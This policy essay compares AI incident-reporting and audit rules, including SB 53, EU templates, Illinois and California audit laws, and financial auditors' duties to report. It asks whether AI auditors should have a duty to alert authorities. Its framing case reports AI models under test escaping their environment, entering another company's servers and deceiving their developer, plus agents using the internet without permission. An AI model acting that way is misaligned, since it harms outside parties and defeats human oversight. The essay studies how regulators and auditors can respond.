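Suppose California's SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could have completed the state's four fields like this:

- Date: 11–12 July 2026.
- Why the incident qualifies: the models deceived their developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.
- Short statement: models under test reached the internet and entered another company's servers.
- Linked to internal use: yes.

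That would probably have satisfied the law, but Cal OES, the state office that receives the reports, would not have known how the models got out or why nobody stopped them. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that officials would need answered, some of which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper. They include:

- How hard was it to escape the test environment?
- What instructions and incentives did the models have?
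- Which safeguards of the public versions had the developer removed?
- How did the developer detect the breach, and how long did that take?
- Had it seen similar incidents before?
- How much effort did it take to stop the models?
- How quickly did it alert the people affected?
- Is any of the harm continuing, and when will testing restart?

The question about earlier incidents would have been especially useful in July, because in May a team at OpenAI had seen agents using the internet without permission.

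The European Commission has published two templates that call for more information. Sidhu and colleagues describe the draft template for high-risk systems, and the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the one for the largest general-purpose models.

| Question | SB 53 | EU draft for high-risk systems | EU template for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
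| When did the incident happen? | Date | Start and end dates | Start and end dates |
| When did the company detect it? | Not asked | Date of detection | Not asked |
| Which system was involved? | Not asked | Database ID, serial or batch number, software version | Model |
| Who suffered harm? | Not asked | Users | Victims or affected group |
| What caused it? | Not asked | Likely cause, then root cause in the final report | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis |

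California's form omits the date of discovery, which starts the 15-day deadline, so Cal OES can't tell from the form alone whether a report is late. The statute requires the reporting mechanism to include the four fields, which may allow the office to add optional questions.

Providers using the template for general-purpose models would eventually answer most of Arnold and Llerena's questions. A provider's first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the available evidence and the response, and must note if any of this is missing. The root cause analysis, which can come later, covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Providers must also describe related patterns, including data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss that nobody had to report on its own if a serious incident follows.

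Providers under the EU's Code of Practice must keep their incident records for at least five years. The American state laws require reports but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. An auditor who arrives six months after an incident depends more on the developer's records than on the incident report.

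### Who can read a filed report

Cal OES must review the reports that developers send it. The office and the Attorney General may share them with other parts of government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The law doesn't list auditors or other AI companies among the recipients.

The anonymised yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will help auditors very little. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If developers file only two reports in a year, officials will struggle to say anything specific without revealing who filed them.

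California might also never learn of some incidents. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to California. A developer that chose this route could comply with SB 53 by reporting only to the federal government.

The rules are stricter still for the summaries that large developers send Cal OES about the risks of using their own models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, which the clause on sharing incident reports doesn't mention. Arnold and Llerena criticise such state limits because assessments of unreleased models may contain the information that matters most to national security.

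Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. They may share it with regulators in other countries only under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If that disclosure contained confidential details missing from OpenAI's public account, California's officials would need such an agreement to get them from the AI Office.

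The AI Act lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and the Office could presumably show them an incident report. But the Act gives no similar access to an auditor the company hires.

In the EU, many medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that assesses them before sale. The 2017 regulation on devices lets a notified body see incident reports about the devices it has certified, through a database that the EU is introducing in stages. A notified body has more power than an auditor because it can withdraw its certificate, but legislators could give AI auditors similar access to reports without that power.

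AI developers can give their incident reports to their auditors without waiting for a new law. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, but that exemption only restricts what the public can get from the state. A contract could require the developer to send the auditor a copy on the day it files. Requiring a list of the events that the developer considered and decided not to report would be even more useful, because the auditor could then check those decisions.

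### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

The six companies that signed the White House accord must soon write contracts of this kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The September accord had no dates. Stan lists those that the companies have since accepted:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
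|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance |

The auditors could start a month before there are any minimum standards to check against. That may be an advantage if they help expose gaps in the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is poorly placed to judge it later.

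None of the listed commitments specifies what the auditor may see, who receives the findings, or whether the auditor may tell the government about an unreported incident. In October the White House said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents", but it addressed that demand to the companies. Unless the contracts say otherwise, an auditor who finds an incident in January will probably be free to report it only to the company, which already knows about it.

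#### What evaluators' contracts allow

Developers usually give evaluators access under a non-disclosure agreement. METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and received sensitive internal information. METR disclosed that this report, unlike its other published reports, needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publication.

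OpenAI had a fair reason to check that METR wasn't publishing its secrets, but a right of approval could also let a developer delay or soften an unwelcome finding without readers being able to tell. METR at least told readers about the approval condition. A contract could limit the company's review to trade secrets and security details, set a deadline for objections, and let the evaluator publish a note whenever the company refuses permission.

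A non-disclosure agreement generally doesn't excuse an evaluator from answering a valid subpoena, but it can stop the evaluator from volunteering information. This restriction matters more when the authorities don't know what to ask for.

### Audits in Illinois and California

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026 requires audits as well as reports. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

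The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, would give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer could forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents, restrict note-taking, require the work to take place on its premises, and impose confidentiality, but it could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

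The amendment is less clear about incidents. It requires an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the incident files. A developer could still argue that the audit doesn't cover whether it met the 72-hour reporting deadline. Against that argument, a clause on accepting federal rules in place of the state's requires federal audits to cover incident reporting, which implies that the Illinois audits do too.

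Suppose the auditor discovers on 1 March 2028 that a developer never reported a loss of control that injured someone. The auditor finishes the report on 31 May. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. Even if the redactions leave the finding in, Illinois may not learn about it until 30 June, 121 days after the auditor did. The amendment doesn't require the auditor to warn the state sooner. It also lets the developer redact trade secrets and security details from the copies officials receive.

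California has regulated AI auditors but does not yet require audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. The framework, which the California Senate describes as voluntary, takes effect in January 2027.

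The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the audited company a report, but nobody has to send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could ask for them years later.

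AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe any "material gaps" in the auditor's evidence or access. If a developer refuses to show its incident files, the auditor has to record that. This could pressure the developer if its board, insurers or customers ask to see the report.

The law protects an auditor's employees who tell the authorities that the auditor has broken the rules on auditing. It gives them no similar protection for reporting that the client hid an incident. An early draft would have prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The Legislature removed that ban, so contracts and professional codes mostly govern confidentiality.

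California may be able to require auditors to warn an authority without passing another statute. AB 1405 lets the state's Government Operations Agency adopt further standards of professional conduct for registered auditors, and these could arguably include such a duty. However, licensed accountants can satisfy that part of the law by following their own profession's rules, so a new duty would not cover many of the audits if the large accountancy firms win most of the work.

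#### Proposals for more audits

In December 2026, a California legislator went further by proposing the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An auditor who is there all year has a better chance of noticing an incident before the company's lawyers decide how to classify it.

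Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the Great American AI Act, which would build on independent verification organisations. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, supports the bill, but its author's organisation, Fathom, helped to develop the idea. An earlier version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act also involved auditors. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the standard they would have certified against applied only to catastrophic risk, with thresholds much like those in SB 53. An auditor could have certified a company under that standard without examining how it handled smaller failures.

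In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as "trust but verify". California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check their claims. Singer and colleagues recommend that the state strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also discuss how officials should sort information about incidents.

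These recommendations address the gaps in the law well. California's four-field form gives an evaluator little to verify, and officials who receive a longer form still need someone who can check it. The advocacy group ARI goes further in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

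One writer of the Carnegie study now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the subject. These moves illustrate how few experts regulators, developers and auditors have to share. They don't discredit the study's recommendations, which would give the companies more work.

### When other auditors must speak

Since the 1990s, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required American financial auditors to escalate illegal acts. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act at a listed company must work out whether one is likely to have occurred. If so, it must inform management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

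The duty to involve the SEC begins only if three further conditions hold. The illegal act must have a material effect on the company's accounts, management and the board must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that failure must be serious enough to affect the auditor's opinion or lead the auditor to resign. The auditor then reports formally to the board. If it reports on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy, it must send its own report to the SEC by Wednesday, whether or not it resigns.

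The one-day deadlines apply only at the end of this process. Before then, the auditor must act "as soon as practicable", and the board gets a chance to fix the problem. The law prevents people from suing the auditor over what it tells the SEC in such a report.

Auditors rarely file these reports. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that the SEC had received only about 30 since the rule took effect, a period that included the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The number is probably low partly because the threat of a report makes boards act, and partly because auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would force them to report a paying client.

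A 1987 British law allowed bank auditors to share information with the Bank of England in good faith without breaching their duty of confidentiality, but did not require them to. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991 amid a huge fraud, an official inquiry recommended turning this right into a duty, and Britain did so in 1994. EU law now requires auditors of banks, insurers and listed companies to report certain serious matters promptly to the authorities, and a report made in good faith does not breach any contract.

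Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor must keep what it learns confidential, but this duty must not obstruct supervision. The platform sends the finished report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes it within three months. It can remove confidential passages from the public version but not from the regulators' copy.

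The platforms' auditors have no duty to alert the Commission when they find something alarming during an audit. But the Commission can demand information from them directly when it investigates a suspected breach.

| Arrangement | Who receives the auditor's findings | Must the auditor alert an authority? |
|---|---|---|
| US listed companies, section 10A | Management and the board | Yes, if the conditions hold and the company doesn't |
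| EU banks, insurers and listed companies | The company and its shareholders | Yes, promptly, about certain serious matters |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, which sends the full report to regulators | No, but it must answer the Commission's questions |
| Illinois AI law, May 2026 version | The developer, which sends the state a redacted report | No |
| AB 1405 (California) | The audited company | No |
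| White House accord | Not specified in the listed commitments | Not specified |

### Should AI auditors have a duty to speak?

The main argument for requiring auditors to report incidents is that an auditor may be the only outsider who knows about one. Bank fraud eventually leaves customers or creditors short of money, but an AI agent that escapes its test environment may leave traces only in the developer's logs and on the computers of someone who can't tell where the intrusion came from. In that case, if the developer decides that the law doesn't require a report, only the auditor can question that decision from outside the company.

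A duty to report would also protect auditors. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a strong reason to accept the client's explanation, and one who speaks out may face a claim for breach of contract. If every auditor has to report, a developer can't avoid the risk of being reported by switching to a more discreet one.

Companies might tell auditors less if auditors have to pass what they see to a regulator. At present an engineer can show an auditor an embarrassing log and ask for advice. Under a reporting requirement, the company's lawyers will want to review the log first, and the auditor may see only what the contract requires.

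A simple comparison helps to show when this objection would succeed. Let *A* be the number of incidents that auditors see without a duty, and *q* the share of those that companies report anyway, perhaps after the auditor urges them to. Let *B* be the number that auditors see with a duty, and assume that they report them all. Considering only incidents that pass through an auditor, the regulator hears of more under the duty if:

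B > qA

Suppose there are 100 incidents. Without a duty to report, auditors see 80 and companies report 30% of these, so the regulator hears of 24. If a duty halves the number that auditors see, but all of those are reported, the regulator hears of 40. But if companies already report 70% of what they show auditors, the duty reduces the number the regulator hears of from 56 to 40.

In both cases, auditors who see only 40 of 80 incidents also can't advise on the other 40, some of which may point to a fault that is still causing harm.

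OpenAI and Anthropic have published serious incidents that no American law clearly required them to report, so *q* may be fairly high for them. It may be lower for incidents that affected no one outside the company, or for companies that get less public attention. No published study measures how AI companies change what they show evaluators when a duty applies, so the size of the drop from *A* to *B* is a guess.

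Financial law reduces the risk that a company will withhold information from its auditor by making it illegal for the company's officers to mislead the auditor. SB 53 and the Illinois law prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk, which may cover a lie to an auditor, but a company could still leave out a file. An auditor's duty to disclose would therefore work better alongside a right of access, a penalty for withholding records, and a published statement of anything the auditor couldn't examine.

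Copying section 10A verbatim would achieve little, because it concerns illegal acts and many incidents that interest an AI regulator break no reporting law. For example, OpenAI could argue that keeping quiet about the wiki incident was legal in the United States. The auditor's duty would need a factual trigger, such as a model entering a stranger's computer system, combined with the company's failure to tell the owner or an authority within a fixed time.

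The auditor would also have to be reasonably sure of the facts. A false alarm could damage a developer, and regulators already risk receiving too many reports. Giving the developer a day or two to correct the auditor, or to file its own report, would prevent most mistakes. But if people are in immediate danger, a day may be too long, and the auditor should be able to go straight to the authorities.

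### What investigators can demand

Authorities can also get past confidentiality by demanding documents. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry it began that summer. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

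The FTC's demands could uncover far more than a state incident report would contain. Internal messages might show when an employee first noticed an incident and who decided not to report it. The agency can also seek documents from anyone else who holds relevant material, including an auditor.

However, the FTC is investigating under its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can only pursue conduct connected to how a company treats or informs consumers. It could readily pursue a company that advertised strong safeguards while hiding their failures. An incident during an internal test would be harder to pursue if the company had made no public claim about it.

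States have used similar powers. Alabama used its consumer protection laws to subpoena OpenAI on 24 August, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. These demands followed OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, so investigators knew which company to approach.

An auditor could give the regulator a starting point for investigating an unreported incident without handing over the client's secrets. Legislators could require a notice containing only the company's name, the date of the event, and a statement that the auditor believes an incident has gone unreported. The regulator would then use its own powers to obtain the logs. Companies would still have some reason to be guarded with auditors, but less than if every document they shared might go straight to the government.

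A regulator can use such a notice only if it can demand records and has staff who can understand them. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports but does not expressly authorize it to demand a developer's logs, so in California the notice would also have to go to the Attorney General.
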